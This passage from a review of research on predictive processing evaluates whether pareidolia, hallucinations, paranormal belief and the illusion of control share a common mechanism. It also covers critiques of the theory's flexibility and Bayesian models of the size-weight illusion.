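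The durations for the four images correlated with one another, as did the questionnaire scores. But none of the bistable measures correlated positively with pareidolia or the questionnaires. The strongest correlation between a pareidolia task and a questionnaire was 0.36, between finding figures in pictures and delusional ideas. It remained after the researchers controlled for hallucination scores, whereas the weaker correlation between pareidolia and hallucinations disappeared once they controlled for delusional ideas. They concluded that the phenomena have no common mechanism, although the results are consistent with a version of predictive processing in which low and high levels of the hierarchy work independently.

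The lack of a link with bistable images is good evidence against a general proneness to illusions, but weaker evidence against a shared computation. Someone with a strong prior for faces should see the faces in Rubin's picture more of the time, but would not necessarily switch between interpretations more slowly. Visual abilities also correlate less than one might expect. Lhotka and colleagues cite research that found few significant correlations even among basic tests such as visual acuity and the detection of faint targets. They also cite research in which susceptibility to one visual illusion was a poor predictor of susceptibility to another.

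The correlation of 0.36 is hard to interpret because of how the researchers scored the picture task. Participants looked at 36 photographs of clouds, woods and man-made objects, and had up to ten seconds to click on any animal, face or human-like body. The researchers had chosen 24 of the photographs because people in a pilot study could find a figure in them, and they scored participants on the share of these figures they found. A high score may therefore reflect skill at spotting hidden shapes, or patience in searching, as much as a tendency to see things that are not there. False alarms on the 12 photographs without a figure would have measured error more directly, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

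The other pareidolia task did measure false alarms. Participants looked for faces or letters in pure noise, as in Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment. About 10% of the noise images produced a false alarm, compared with more than a third in the earlier experiment, where participants had been told that half of the images contained a target. Lhotka and colleagues told participants only that the targets would be very hard to detect, so that nobody would feel obliged to report one. The lower rate fits predictive processing, since these participants had less reason to expect a target, but it also fits the possibility that many of the original reports were attempts to comply.

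Participants made so few false alarms that the task could hardly distinguish between them. Twenty-five of the 82 made none, and the false-alarm rate did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Lhotka and colleagues point out that a study of more than 1,000 people found a correlation of only 0.14 between false alarms in a detection task and hallucination-like experiences. A study of 82 people would detect a correlation that small about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 400 people.

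### Belief, imagery and false faces

In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) asked 723 people, a sample large enough to detect small effects, to look for either faces or houses in noisy images. Half of the images in the first block contained one. Before the second block, they told participants, correctly, that the share would change to either a quarter or three quarters. Afterwards, participants answered questions about paranormal beliefs and conspiracy theories.

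People with stronger paranormal beliefs gave more false alarms, had slightly lower sensitivity (d′) and leaned slightly more towards "yes" (a lower c). But they missed no fewer real faces and houses, so a general habit of saying "yes" does not explain the result. They were more confident in their false alarms, but not in their answers to images that contained a face or house. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs gave more false alarms only when three quarters of the images contained a target.

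Paranormal belief had a small effect. An increase of one standard deviation in belief raised the odds of a false alarm by about 10%, which would raise a false-alarm rate of 22% to about 24%. Changing the share of real targets from a quarter to three quarters raised the false-alarm rate from 15% to 26%.

Believers saw extra houses as readily as extra faces, so an excessive readiness to detect agents does not explain the link. They also did not adjust their criterion more than other people when the researchers announced the new share of targets, as someone who gives all priors too much weight should. If believers have unusually strong priors, those priors are probably about particular things, or were formed before the experiment, rather than a general preference for expectation over evidence.

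Salge and colleagues tested whether the vividness of people's mental images explains why some see more illusory faces than others. Participants who could picture things more vividly reported more faces in noise that never contained one (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings). In another group, who were told to say "yes" only if they thought they had really seen a face, the correlation was 0.21 and the evidence for it was weak. Part of the original relationship may therefore have depended on how people responded to the suggestive instruction given to the first group.

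In two further experiments, participants watched changing noise, which sometimes contained a faint real face, for over five minutes at a time and pressed a key when they saw a face. When the noise consisted of light and dark blotches, people with more vivid imagery again reported more false faces. People who reported more false faces were also less sure of the real ones, which suggested to Salge and colleagues that they had trouble telling what they saw from what they imagined. When the noise was fine and uniform, like the static on an old television, people reported about as many false faces, but those with more vivid imagery did not report more. Salge and colleagues suggest that people could mistake any dark cluster in the uniform noise for a face, but had to rely on imagination in the blotchy noise. With only 23 to 42 people in each analysis, these differences are uncertain. If they are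 real, even two versions of the same pareidolia task can produce errors with different causes.

Responsiveness to suggestion is another possible shared cause. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* reports that people who respond strongly to imaginative suggestions also report more of certain unusual experiences, such as hearing sounds while watching silent images, or a tingling scalp. The trait did not explain how strongly people experienced two classic line-length illusions. Responsiveness to suggestion could therefore link errors that depend on what people believe will happen, such as seeing faces that aren't there after a suggestive instruction, but not illusions that occur whatever people believe.

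Some psychologists think these errors are linked by a broader personality trait, positive schizotypy, which is the tendency of healthy people to have mild versions of psychotic experiences, such as odd perceptions and magical ideas. Earlier studies had found that people high in this trait saw more faces in noise and more words in strings of letters. In *No Correlation Between Perception of Meaning and Positive Schizotypy*, Tagami and Imaizumi (2020) showed 35 female students in Japan pictures for about a seventh of a second and asked them to judge whether each showed something meaningful. The students' schizotypy scores did not predict their false alarms, sensitivity or response bias. But the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a correlation of 0.5. With 35 people, they would have detected a correlation of 0.14 only about one time in eight, so the result counts against a strong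 relationship but not a weak one.

*The neuromodulator of exploration* proposes that the brain chemical dopamine links apophenia to openness, the personality trait that covers curiosity and imagination. In this theory, dopamine motivates people to explore whatever is uncertain, and one part of the dopamine system responds to the value of information. People in whom this part is more active should be more open. They may also see patterns where there are none, because they treat more events as worth investigating.

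The evidence for the link with openness is mixed. *A Re-Evaluation of the Utility of Symptom Checklist-90-Revised* describes the associations between openness and psychoticism, a trait close to positive schizotypy, as weak and inconsistent. According to *Conceptualizing a less paranoid schizophrenia*, this may be because openness combines two things. People with a strong interest in aesthetics tend to have more of these experiences, while people with a strong interest in ideas tend to have fewer. A questionnaire that adds the two together could show no relationship.

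In *Creative, yet not unique*, Rominger, Papousek and colleagues found that both creative people and believers in the paranormal saw more meaning in random arrangements than other people did, but only the believers found more meanings that nobody else saw. A single score for apophenia would not capture this difference. Even a reliable score would show only that certain tendencies occur together, not why.

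### Paranormal belief and useless medicines

None of these studies included a task about cause or control. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015) used one in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*. They asked 64 psychology students to act as doctors and decide which of 40 patients should receive a medicine. In one version, 75% of patients recovered with or without it. In the other, the medicine raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%.

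Students with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the useless medicine as more effective (r = 0.28), but belief made no difference to their ratings of the medicine that worked. They also gave the useless medicine to more patients (r = 0.39). Students who gave it more often tended to rate it higher, and when the researchers controlled for this, the effect of belief on the ratings fell from 0.28 to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Believers seem to have developed stronger illusions because they saw more patients recover after taking the medicine and fewer recover without it.

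The biased-sampling explanation does not need a strong prior. Active inference could accommodate it, since its simulated agents also miss the truth by acting too often to get what they want. But the study cannot show why believers gave the medicine more often. They may have started out more confident that medicines work, in which case a prior would be the original cause. Biased sampling also does not explain every group difference, since the pathological gamblers rated a useless medicine higher without giving it significantly more often.

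The motivational explanation had less support. Questionnaire scores for how much the students wanted control, and how far they thought people control their own lives, did not correlate significantly with the ratings of the useless medicine. *An altered 'perception of illusory control'* (Dolan, 2018) reports a later study that also found highly superstitious people more susceptible to causal illusions.

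Paranormal belief is associated with both seeing faces that aren't there (false alarms) and illusions of causality, but this doesn't show that the two errors go together. Suppose belief correlates at 0.1 with false alarms, the effect size that Müller and Hartmann planned their study to detect, and at 0.28 with ratings of a useless medicine. If belief is the only connection between the two errors, they should correlate at 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.03, and researchers would need some 10,000 people to detect this reliably. If there are other connections, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.93 to 0.98. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both tasks.

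### Does losing control make people see patterns?

An experiment can test for a shared cause more directly than a correlation, because the researcher changes the supposed cause and measures the effect on the errors. Whitson and Galinsky reported six such experiments in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008). In one, participants thought about events they could not control and then looked for images in pictures that resembled snow on a television screen. People who lacked control saw more images in noise and more false correlations in stock market information than other participants did. They were also more likely to perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions.

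Whitson and Galinsky proposed that all these errors satisfy a need for structure. In their experiments, people who lacked control had a greater need for structure, and lacking control had less effect on pattern perception when participants had a chance to affirm their sense of self. Superstitions often involve a false belief that one's own actions influence events, so this theory connects pareidolia with the illusion of control.

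If people see patterns to make up for a lack of control, those who already have a strong illusion of control should see fewer false images, because they have less to make up for. If a shared trait caused both errors, these people would see more false images. The compensation theory also does not require predictive processing, because it explains the errors by what people want rather than what they expect.

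*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments that made participants feel less in control. Three measured magical thinking, two the detection of agents, one conspiracy beliefs and one paranormal beliefs. None showed an effect. A Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that there was no effect, whereas a non-significant result alone might only mean that the study was too small.

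Van Elk and Lodder also repeated an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found a relatively small average effect and strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. If 40 teams test a procedure that does nothing, about one will find a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. If only that team publishes, the procedure will appear to work.

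These results do not rule out the theory. Van Elk and Lodder mainly doubt the usual procedure, in which participants recall a time when they lacked control, because a few minutes of remembering may not change how much control people feel they have now. Real and lasting loss of control could still have an effect. But the results of other attempts are also inconsistent. In *Lacking Control*, people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, while those who lacked control in good circumstances saw many fewer images than people with full control. *Rationality and perception*, a Norwegian thesis, reports that people who felt they lacked control became more reluctant to report a pattern and performed worse. Whitson and Galinsky's experiments are therefore weak support for a common cause, even though they tested more kinds of error than most other studies.

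### Strong and weak priors in psychosis

Researchers disagree about whether priors in psychosis are too strong or too weak, even though predictive processing should be easiest to test where false perceptions and beliefs are most severe. The false tones that voice-hearers reported after a light support the strong-prior view. Other researchers attribute delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, to weak priors at the sensory levels. On this account, the brain predicts ordinary sights and sounds poorly, so trivial events produce large prediction errors and seem important. The person then adopts an unusual belief to explain why.

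A hierarchical version of the theory combines weak and strong priors. Suppose a low level of the brain gives its prior a precision of 0.25 and an incoming sound a precision of 1. Its estimate then moves four fifths of the way towards every chance variation in the sound, so a neighbour's slamming door stands out each time. Suppose also that a higher level encodes the belief that the neighbour is sending messages. If this belief has a precision of 4 and contrary evidence has a precision of 1, the belief moves only a fifth of the way towards the evidence. The weak low-level prior would produce strange experiences, and the person would keep explaining them the same way because the high-level prior is strong.

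Lhotka and colleagues describe an earlier study of healthy people that fits this version. Participants with more delusional ideas had less stable perceptions of a bistable image, a sign of weak sensory priors, and a belief about what they would see influenced them more. Lhotka and colleagues did not find the link with stability, possibly because they showed images continuously, whereas the earlier study repeatedly removed the image and showed it again. They also suggest that weak sensory priors make it easier to reinterpret a clear photograph as a face. The usual explanation of pareidolia in noise is a strong prior, so if they are right, weak and strong priors can produce the same kind of error. A theory that allows both needs independent evidence of which one applies.

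In the study of early psychosis, healthy people's perceptual and cognitive priors tended to be strong or weak together, but among people at risk of psychosis, those with stronger cognitive priors tended to have weaker perceptual ones (correlation −0.33). This would be expected if the balance between levels changes as psychosis develops. However, the negative correlation was not statistically significant, and the comparison between the groups was a secondary analysis that did not fully correct for the number of tests.

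In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) asked whether the source of an expectation matters as well as its level. They distorted recordings of single words to sound like harsh noise. In the first experiment, 92 healthy people heard each item five times, each time more clearly. Half of the items were real words, and the other half were unintelligible versions with the high and low frequencies swapped. Participants said whether they heard a word and, if so, typed it.

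People who reported more hallucination-like experiences were worse at telling words from the swapped versions, especially when the recordings were clear. Judging by the group averages, the more prone half of the participants heard a word in about 29% of the swapped recordings at the highest clarity, compared with 17% for the other half. Both halves recognized just over 80% of the real words. The two halves' difference in response bias was about the same however clear the recordings were. A stronger general prior for speech does not predict this, because its influence should shrink as the sound improves. Poorer discrimination fits the claim that something is wrong at the lower levels of processing.

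In the second experiment, the researchers analysed the answers of 98 people who started each trial with an expectation about the word. Sometimes they saw a written word, supposedly a guess by speech-recognition software. At other times they heard the recording once and typed their own guess. The researchers made each kind of expectation right half of the time. To make a participant's own guess right, a computer turned the word they had just typed into a distorted recording and played it.

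The more prone participants were to hallucinations, the longer they stuck to their own wrong guesses as the sound became clearer. They were no more influenced by wrong written words than other participants were, and correct written words helped them less. Batkovskyte and colleagues conclude that hallucination-prone people give too much weight to expectations they generate themselves and too little to those that come from others. The effects were small. On a scale from −1 (the answer matches the guess) to 1 (it matches the recording), a rise of one standard deviation in proneness moved answers about 0.04 towards a person's own wrong guess.

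This result refines the strong-prior account and makes a general habit of overweighting priors less likely. It could also explain why the announced percentage of targets had no special influence on paranormal believers, since that expectation came from the experimenter. If people who trust their own guesses too much also trust their own actions too much, hallucinations and illusions of control would have a common source. This is only a possibility, because the experiments included no task about control.

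Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, tried to make the competing theories precise enough to compare. They simulated a listener who learns how often a sound occurs and how rewarding it is to answer "yes", and combines both with the sensory evidence. They then changed one part of the simulation at a time. They considered a change promising only if it reproduced both of the patterns repeatedly found in people who hallucinate, which are more "yes" answers and more confident false alarms.

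| Change in the simulated listener | More "yes" answers | More confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier hearing | No | Yes |
| Slower learning | No | No |
| Slower learning, with a strong expectation of sounds from the start | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more from sounds than from silences | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more from rewards than from their absence | No | Yes |
| Learning faster when a sound and a reward occur together | Yes | Yes |

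Buck and colleagues treat a strong prior as slow learning, because a slow learner keeps old expectations despite new evidence. But a slow learner has a bias only if they start out expecting sounds too often. Suppose sounds occur half of the time, and listeners start out expecting them 75% of the time, then move their expectation a fixed share of the way towards each outcome. After 50 trials, a listener who moves a tenth of the way expects a sound about 50% of the time, while one who moves a hundredth of the way still expects a sound 65% of the time.

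The main rival to the strong-prior account in their review is the theory of "aberrant salience", in which the brain attaches importance to irrelevant events, perhaps because excess dopamine distorts learning from rewards. Buck and colleagues consider the version with stronger learning from rewards less promising because it did not reproduce both patterns. They do not reject the whole theory, because the listener who learns faster when sounds and rewards coincide is broadly consistent with it. To separate the remaining explanations, they propose a task that varies how often a sound occurs and, independently, how often a "yes" answer brings an extra reward.

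Their model also shows how errors could share a type of computation without occurring in the same people. Expectations about sounds and about rewards follow the same learning rule, but each has its own learning rate and dopamine pathway. Someone who learns twice as much from wins as from losses will come to expect a win two thirds of the time from a machine that pays out half the time. However, this bias did not make the simulated listener more likely to report sounds. A drug that raised dopamine in both pathways might still increase both kinds of error. Giving the same people a noise task and a useless-medicine task, with and without such a drug, would test whether the errors change together.

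## Can a theory this flexible be tested?

Popular accounts often attribute both hearing words in noise and feeling in control of chance events to the brain's predictions. BBC Science Focus' *5 illusions that reveal how your brain warps reality*, for example, includes both a garbled recording that becomes clear once the listener knows what it contains and the placebo buttons found at pedestrian crossings and in lifts. Buck and colleagues showed in simulations that errors can share a type of computation without occurring in the same people, so a lack of correlation between them cannot refute the theory. Critics therefore ask what result could refute it.

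### What a unifying theory has to do

Clark has called predictive processing "the first truly unifying account of perception, cognition, and action", and Hohwy has written that it explains "perception and action and everything mental in between". In *Unification by Fiat*, Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) argue that such claims are premature. They expect a unifying theory to be general, covering as many phenomena as possible, and simple, using few principles. It should also be homogeneous, meaning that its claims are connected and don't just share a name. Someone who believes that coffee causes headaches and that the moon causes tides has two theories, because no single fact could count against both. Finally, a unifying theory should be systematic, with principles that determine which explanation applies to which case.

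Litwin and Miłkowski say that predictive processing falls short on all four criteria, but most of their argument concerns the last two. The errors in this report illustrate that argument, because supporters explain each with a different assumption. They assume a standing prior for faces to explain why people see a face in a power socket, and a prior for being the cause to explain why people think a useless button works. To explain a gambler's optimism, they treat preferences as predictions. If an experiment showed that people have no prior for being the cause, that would not affect the explanation of the face.

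Litwin and Miłkowski's main example is the word "precision". Researchers have equated this mathematical quantity with confidence, trust, attention and salience, the quality that makes something stand out. But these can change separately. For example, the ideal observer who reported absent tones became more confident when its prior rose and the precision of the sound stayed the same. A theorist who calls both quantities "precision" can seem to explain a feeling of certainty without saying how the brain produces it. Litwin and Miłkowski cite Clark and a co-author, who used the phrase "magic modulator" for the risk that precision becomes adjustable enough to fit anything.

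They also accuse researchers of a "consistency fallacy", treating results that merely fit a theory as evidence for it. Psychoanalysis is the classic example. If a client denies that their troubles come from their father, the analyst can say they have repressed the memory. If the client agrees, the analyst can credit them with insight.

One of their cases is the rubber-hand illusion, in which people feel that an artificial hand is their own after seeing someone stroke it in time with strokes on their real, hidden hand. Limanowski and Blankenburg compared nine models of how brain areas influence one another during the illusion, in which the upward connections, the downward connections or both became stronger. A model with stronger upward connections fitted best, which they interpreted as prediction errors travelling up the hierarchy. Litwin and Miłkowski wrote equally plausible predictive explanations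 for the two other patterns. They also offered a simpler explanation of the actual result, that matching sights and touches send a stronger signal to the area that combines them.

Under Bayes' rule, this flexibility reduces the support that predictive processing gets from a result that fits it. Suppose predictive processing allows all three patterns and gives each a probability of one third, while the simpler explanation gives the upward pattern a probability of 0.9. Observing the upward pattern then favours the simpler explanation by 2.7 to 1, even though it fits both. If predictive processing had ruled out the other two patterns in advance, the result would have supported the two explanations about equally.

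Supporters reply that every promising new theory attracts some careless work. Litwin and Miłkowski accept this, but say they know of nobody in the field who has criticised the excess, and that writers such as Clark and Hohwy have instead cited the growing number of applications in the theory's favour. Supporters also argue that unification is valuable even without new predictions. Copernicus did not predict the planets' positions better than Ptolemy, but his theory was more systematic. Litwin and Miłkowski agree that unification would count as progress, provided the theory allows new inferences about how the phenomena are connected.

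Andersen's model of agency detection meets that condition because it connects false sightings of people with false sightings of tumbleweed. Van Elk and Aleman promised testable hypotheses from their broader account of religious experience, but Litwin and Miłkowski found only open questions in the table that was supposed to list them.

### Four meanings of "prior"

"Prior" has the same problem as "precision", because explanations of these errors use the word for at least four different things.

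| What "prior" refers to | Result it would explain | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction given a minute ago | People told to expect voices report more absent ones | A new instruction, if people believe it |
| A lifelong expectation | Players assume a similar chance of success in two unrelated games | Long experience to the contrary |
| The tuning of a detector | A power socket looks like a face | Learning from different images |
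| A wish | People claim control more often after wins than after losses | A change in what they want |

The strength of an expectation can be measured by how much new evidence changes it. When an announced rate of 75% counted as much as 20 earlier recordings, 20 clear recordings lowered a listener's expectation to 63%. If it had counted as much as 10,000, the same 20 would have lowered the expectation only to 74.95%. An expectation learned over a lifetime should therefore hardly change during an experiment. But people quickly adapt when light stops coming from above, and Litwin and Miłkowski say the theory has a further problem because recent experience overrides such long-standing assumptions so easily.

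Litwin and Miłkowski find a related contradiction in models of psychosis that combine weak low-level priors with strong high-level ones. According to predictive processing, higher levels of the hierarchy represent more lasting regularities, so the assumption that faces bulge outwards should be near the top. The models place it near the bottom and reserve the top for associations participants learned in the laboratory, such as one between wearing a pair of glasses and the direction an ambiguous figure seems to rotate. Supporters could answer that levels differ in how abstract they are, not in how long their contents last, but Litwin and Miłkowski point out that theorists have not settled what orders the hierarchy.

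The four meanings also differ in whether they make pareidolia and the illusion of control the same kind of error. Expectations based on instructions or recent experience can explain both, because hearing that most recordings contain a voice and seeing most unsprayed eggs mutate both change a person's estimate of how often something happens. But a driver can see a grin on the car ahead without having just been told to expect one. Lifelong expectations also cover both errors, since faces are common and most switches work. The errors then have the same form but different contents, so Anna can have a strong prior for ghosts and a weak one for buttons.

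Detector tuning explains why people see a face in a socket. A theorist could extend it to the illusion of control by proposing a detector for causes that responds to any event that promptly follows an action. People would then be wrong about the lift button for the same reason they are wrong about the socket, and expectation would play no part. Wishful thinking explains gamblers' errors better than it explains seeing faces, because many of the figures people see in the dark are ones they hope not to meet.

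Learned expectation is therefore the only meaning that covers both errors and keeps the theory distinctive. It explains the laboratory results with noise fairly well, but it is weakest for the best-known cases, which are the grin seen in daylight and the useless medicine that people rate above 50.

### When perception moves away from expectation

In the size–weight illusion, people lift two objects of equal weight and feel that the smaller one is heavier. A simple prior that larger objects weigh more predicts the opposite. Suppose two boxes each weigh 500 g, but a person expects the large one to weigh 800 g and the small one 200 g. If the prior has a precision of 1 and the sensation of lifting has a precision of 4, the large box should feel like (800 + 2,000) ÷ 5 = 560 g and the small one like (200 + 2,000) ÷ 5 = 440 g.

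According to *Size, weight, and expectations*, the most common explanation is that people judge weight relative to the weight they expected. The small box is 300 g heavier than expected, the large one is 300 g lighter, and people feel the contrast. The illusion can change after prolonged training, which suggests that it depends on a learned link between size and weight. On this explanation, people perceive something like the prediction error. Supporters of predictive processing who adopt it need to explain why people feel the error when they lift a box but see the prediction when they look for a face in noise.

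Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, tried to preserve a Bayesian account of perception by adding hypotheses about density. In their model, the brain evaluates competing categories of the two objects' relative density, then uses the result to estimate their weights.

Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, changed the likelihood instead. The starting point is that the brain has limited resources and represents common weights more finely than rare ones. What counts as common depends on size, because larger everyday objects tend to be heavier (a correlation of 0.67 in the sample Bays used). Someone who lifts a small, unusually heavy box gets a sensation that is compatible with a narrow range of lighter weights, which the brain distinguishes well, and a wide range of heavier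 ones, which it distinguishes poorly. The average of the compatible weights is therefore above the true one. In Bays's model,

bias ∝ rate at which 1 ÷ p² changes with weight

where p is how common a weight is among objects of that size. If p follows a bell curve, an object one standard deviation heavier than usual feels too heavy by about four times as much as an object half a standard deviation heavier.

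This repair is more testable than a prior chosen just to fit the illusion, because the same p also determines how much a person's estimates should vary from one lift to the next. Bays tested the model on data from 30 people who had compared cubes of equal mass and different volume. It reproduced the size of the illusion and much of the variability, although it underestimated how much variability differed between pairs of the lighter cubes. It also accounts for the finding that a block that looks like metal feels lighter than an equally heavy one that looks like polystyrene. But the expectations that fitted the participants best were about nine times as spread out as the weights of real objects of a given size, so the model does not yet show that people learned them from everyday objects.

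*The size-weight illusion and beyond* tested the Bayesian repairs more stringently, using 105 pairs of objects that differed in weight, size or both. Peters and colleagues' model explained only 41% of the variation in people's errors, and did best when it assumed that objects almost never have equal density. A new model similar to Bays's explained nearly 99%, but so did a simple formula with fewer adjustable numbers and no theoretical basis. The new model also predicted that the variability of people's estimates would depend mainly on the difference in size between the objects, but it depended mainly on the difference in weight. Each participant gave only two estimates per pair, so this last test relies on group data.

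The study concludes that the illusion is not Bayesian, and warns that "any pattern of bias can be explained with a complex enough prior". It also cites evidence that people soon stop using too much force to lift the large object, while the illusion persists. Lifting force and perceived heaviness therefore seem to depend on different expectations. Buckingham and MacDonald similarly conclude in *The weight of expectation* that the illusion comes from implicit expectations, not from the ones people would state.

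In models like Bays's, noise in the stimulus itself, such as fog or hiss, pulls perception towards what is common, while noise in the brain's own coding can push it away. Adding hiss to a recording should therefore make people hear what they expect, which fits the experiment with voices in a forest. But the theory no longer implies in general that people perceive what they expect, so its supporters must identify the main source of noise before they can predict the direction of an error.

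The problem extends beyond weight. Many theories hold that the brain strengthens expected signals, which helps people see quickly and accurately in poor conditions. Researchers who study movement often hold that the brain suppresses expected signals. A person who reaches for a cup hardly notices the touch they predicted, so they can react if the cup slips. This conflict is known as the perceptual prediction paradox. One proposed solution is that perception first leans towards what is expected, and a later process then emphasizes anything surprising enough to matter. This solution is testable only if it specifies in advance when the change happens and how much surprise triggers it. Otherwise a supporter could attribute any illusory face to the early stage and any failure to see one to the late stage.

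Medical Xpress (2020) describes an experiment in which volunteers saw two overlapping patterns of stripes, followed quickly by one of the patterns alone, and reported the direction of the last stripes. They were usually right, but sometimes they saw stripes at right angles to the ones on the screen, which matched the difference between the two images. Robert Staadt, the study's first author, suggests that they were directly seeing the prediction error. That may be correct, but predictive processing is also used to explain illusions in which people see what they predict. Neither kind of illusion can support the theory without a rule for when each should happen.

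### Seeing what one knows to be false

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal after you measure them. Suppose the eyes make one line look 20% longer, with a precision of 1, and a ruler shows no difference, with a precision of 99. Weighted by precision, the combined estimate should be a difference of 0.2%, which is too small to notice. The illusion can persist only if the visual system ignores the more precise measurement.

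Supporters have replied that the brain handles very general regularities at low levels, which exchange little information with the levels that represent the ruler's measurement. This could also explain why a driver who has recognized a car still sees a grin on it. But the theory's central claim is that the levels constantly correct one another, and that claim loses much of its content if supporters can assume weak communication wherever an illusion persists. A better version would specify which levels communicate weakly and use this to predict which illusions knowledge can remove.

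*Updating our Theories of Perceiving* reviews two attempts by supporters of predictive processing to explain such illusions, one conservative and one radical, and rejects both. It instead draws on radical enactivism, the philosophical view that basic perceiving does not represent the world as being any particular way. If that is right, perception contains no false claim for knowledge to correct, but it is also harder to say in what sense seeing a face on a socket is a mistake.

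Illusions of control can also persist in behaviour when people know better, as when someone keeps pressing a lift button they know is dead. But that person may press out of habit or frustration without feeling any control, whereas the driver really does see a face. To treat the button as a counterpart to the Müller-Lyer illusion, an experimenter would have to show that the feeling of control persists as well as the pressing.

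### Wanting and predicting

Philosophers also object to the claim that prediction explains action. On the traditional view, which they associate with David Hume, a belief represents how the world is, and a desire moves a person to change it. If the brain only predicts, it is unclear what role desires play. The dark-room problem is one form of this objection. Clark answers that desires are predictions of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and that their precision determines how strongly they move us.

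In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss a difficulty that the philosopher Colin Klein raised for this answer. If "when I am thirsty, I drink" is an ordinary prediction, evidence should be able to change it. Suppose a hiker starts out as if they had drunk on 9 of 10 thirsty occasions, then gets thirsty 10 more times in a desert with no water. The prediction would fall to 9 in 20, and the hiker would become less inclined to drink. To prevent this, the prediction has to resist evidence, but it also has to change at once if the hiker learns that the water is contaminated. A person with separate beliefs and desires can learn about the water without any complicated exceptions.

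Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two theories that writers often confuse. In the optimistic version, agents predict good outcomes and act to make the predictions true. In the newer version, an agent estimates what state the world is in and separately scores its plans, partly by how well they would lead to preferred outcomes. Such an agent can believe it is in one state while preferring another, so it has something that works like a desire. Supporters must therefore choose between a theory with only one kind of mental state and one that covers all of human action.

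The choice of version matters for the illusion of control. In the optimistic version, a player who wants to win expects to win, which could inflate their sense of control. In the newer version, a player can badly want the button to work and still conclude that it does nothing. To explain wishful thinking, it needs an extra assumption that preferences can affect beliefs, as in the equation by Friston and colleagues that gives extra weight to valued situations. The newer version explains motivation better, but without that assumption it explains less about why people overestimate their control. Neither version uses a person's desires to explain why they see a face in a socket.

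### Beliefs that protect themselves

Predictive processing can also be used to explain why false beliefs outlast the experience that prompted them. One account of delusions starts with a faulty predictor, which Frith and Friston compare to a car whose oversensitive warning light is almost always on. A garage finds nothing wrong, so the driver concludes that the garage is incompetent. When an independent guide approves the garage, the driver decides that the guide is corrupt.

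But many healthy people hold strange beliefs firmly. In *When people hold weird beliefs and can't give them up*, a master's dissertation supervised by Clark, Kaltenboeck (2016) proposes that a belief can "hijack" a predictor that works normally. A child who hears about spirits from trusted parents has good reason to believe in them. As in Andersen's account of spirits, the belief then lasts if nobody can check it. Someone told that there is a coffee stain on their shirt can look down, but almost nothing could count as evidence against an invisible being that hides at will.

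In terms of Bayes' rule, such a belief gives every observation a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose someone is 90% sure that their house is haunted by a ghost that makes a noise one night in ten, and that the house is otherwise silent. After 20 silent nights, their confidence should fall to 52%. If the ghost makes a noise only one night in a hundred, their confidence should fall to 88%, and if the ghost never makes a noise, it should stay at 90%.

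The belief can also include instructions about whom to trust. Suppose the same person hears an argument that an honest critic would be 20 times as likely to make if there were no ghost. If they trust the critic, their confidence drops from 90% to 31%. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the critic is honest, and that a dishonest one would make the argument whether or not there was a ghost, it drops only to 89%. A community that warns its members against outsiders therefore protects its beliefs even if everyone reasons well. Kaltenboeck adds that such beliefs lead people to choose friends and books that agree with them.

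Strong expectations may produce experiences that seem to support them. Kaltenboeck cites an experiment by Merckelbach and van de Ven in which people listened to white noise after being told it might contain a faint recording of "White Christmas". Almost a third reported hearing the song, although it was never played. They may have heard it or just complied with the suggestion, but in either case a listener who trusted the experience would count it as evidence.

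This better explains why beliefs persist than how a particular illusion arises, and it fits some beliefs about control. A gambler who believes that a ritual works only with full concentration can blame every loss on a lapse. Seeing a face on a socket requires no such excuse, because the illusion does not depend on a lasting belief.

Kaltenboeck also reports a remark by Clark that the mathematics allows any behaviour to count as optimal, given the right priors. The complete class theorem, which is behind the remark, is narrower. Roughly, it covers strategies for which no alternative does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Even so, it shows why finding a prior that fits somebody's behaviour proves little. The prior needs other support, as in the study where a single prior explained each player's choices in two different games.

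### Control without prediction

Some researchers who study action deny that it requires prediction. In perceptual control theory, which the American scientist William Powers set out in 1973, people act to keep what they perceive close to an internal reference value. For example, a driver may want to keep the car in the middle of the lane when a crosswind pushes it 20 cm to the right. If the driver removes half of the remaining gap at each step, the car is 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5 cm from the middle. The driver corrects for the wind without forecasting it, modeling the car or calculating probabilities.

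An explanation of the illusion of control follows fairly directly. A person in a lift who wants the doors closed but sees them open presses the button until they close. The gap between goal and perception then disappears, whether or not the button is connected. If closing that gap is what makes people feel in control, a dead button should feel like a working one. This also fits Schreiner and colleagues' experiment, in which people felt more control whenever the target turned green, whatever their hand had done. The explanation uses no prior, but it does not explain why people judge a medicine effective when someone else takes it and recovers.

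Perceptual control theory extends less easily to pareidolia. A person who notices a face in an electrical socket was not trying to see one, so a supporter of the theory would have to add something like a broad face detector. The theory therefore explains fewer of the errors than predictive processing does, but with fewer assumptions.

The two theories may also be more similar than they appear. In active inference, the predicted hand position that starts a movement serves as Powers's reference value. The theories still differ on whether the brain also needs a model of how its actions cause sensations. The dead lift button cannot settle this, because both theories imply that the person will feel satisfied when the doors close.

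### What is known about the brain

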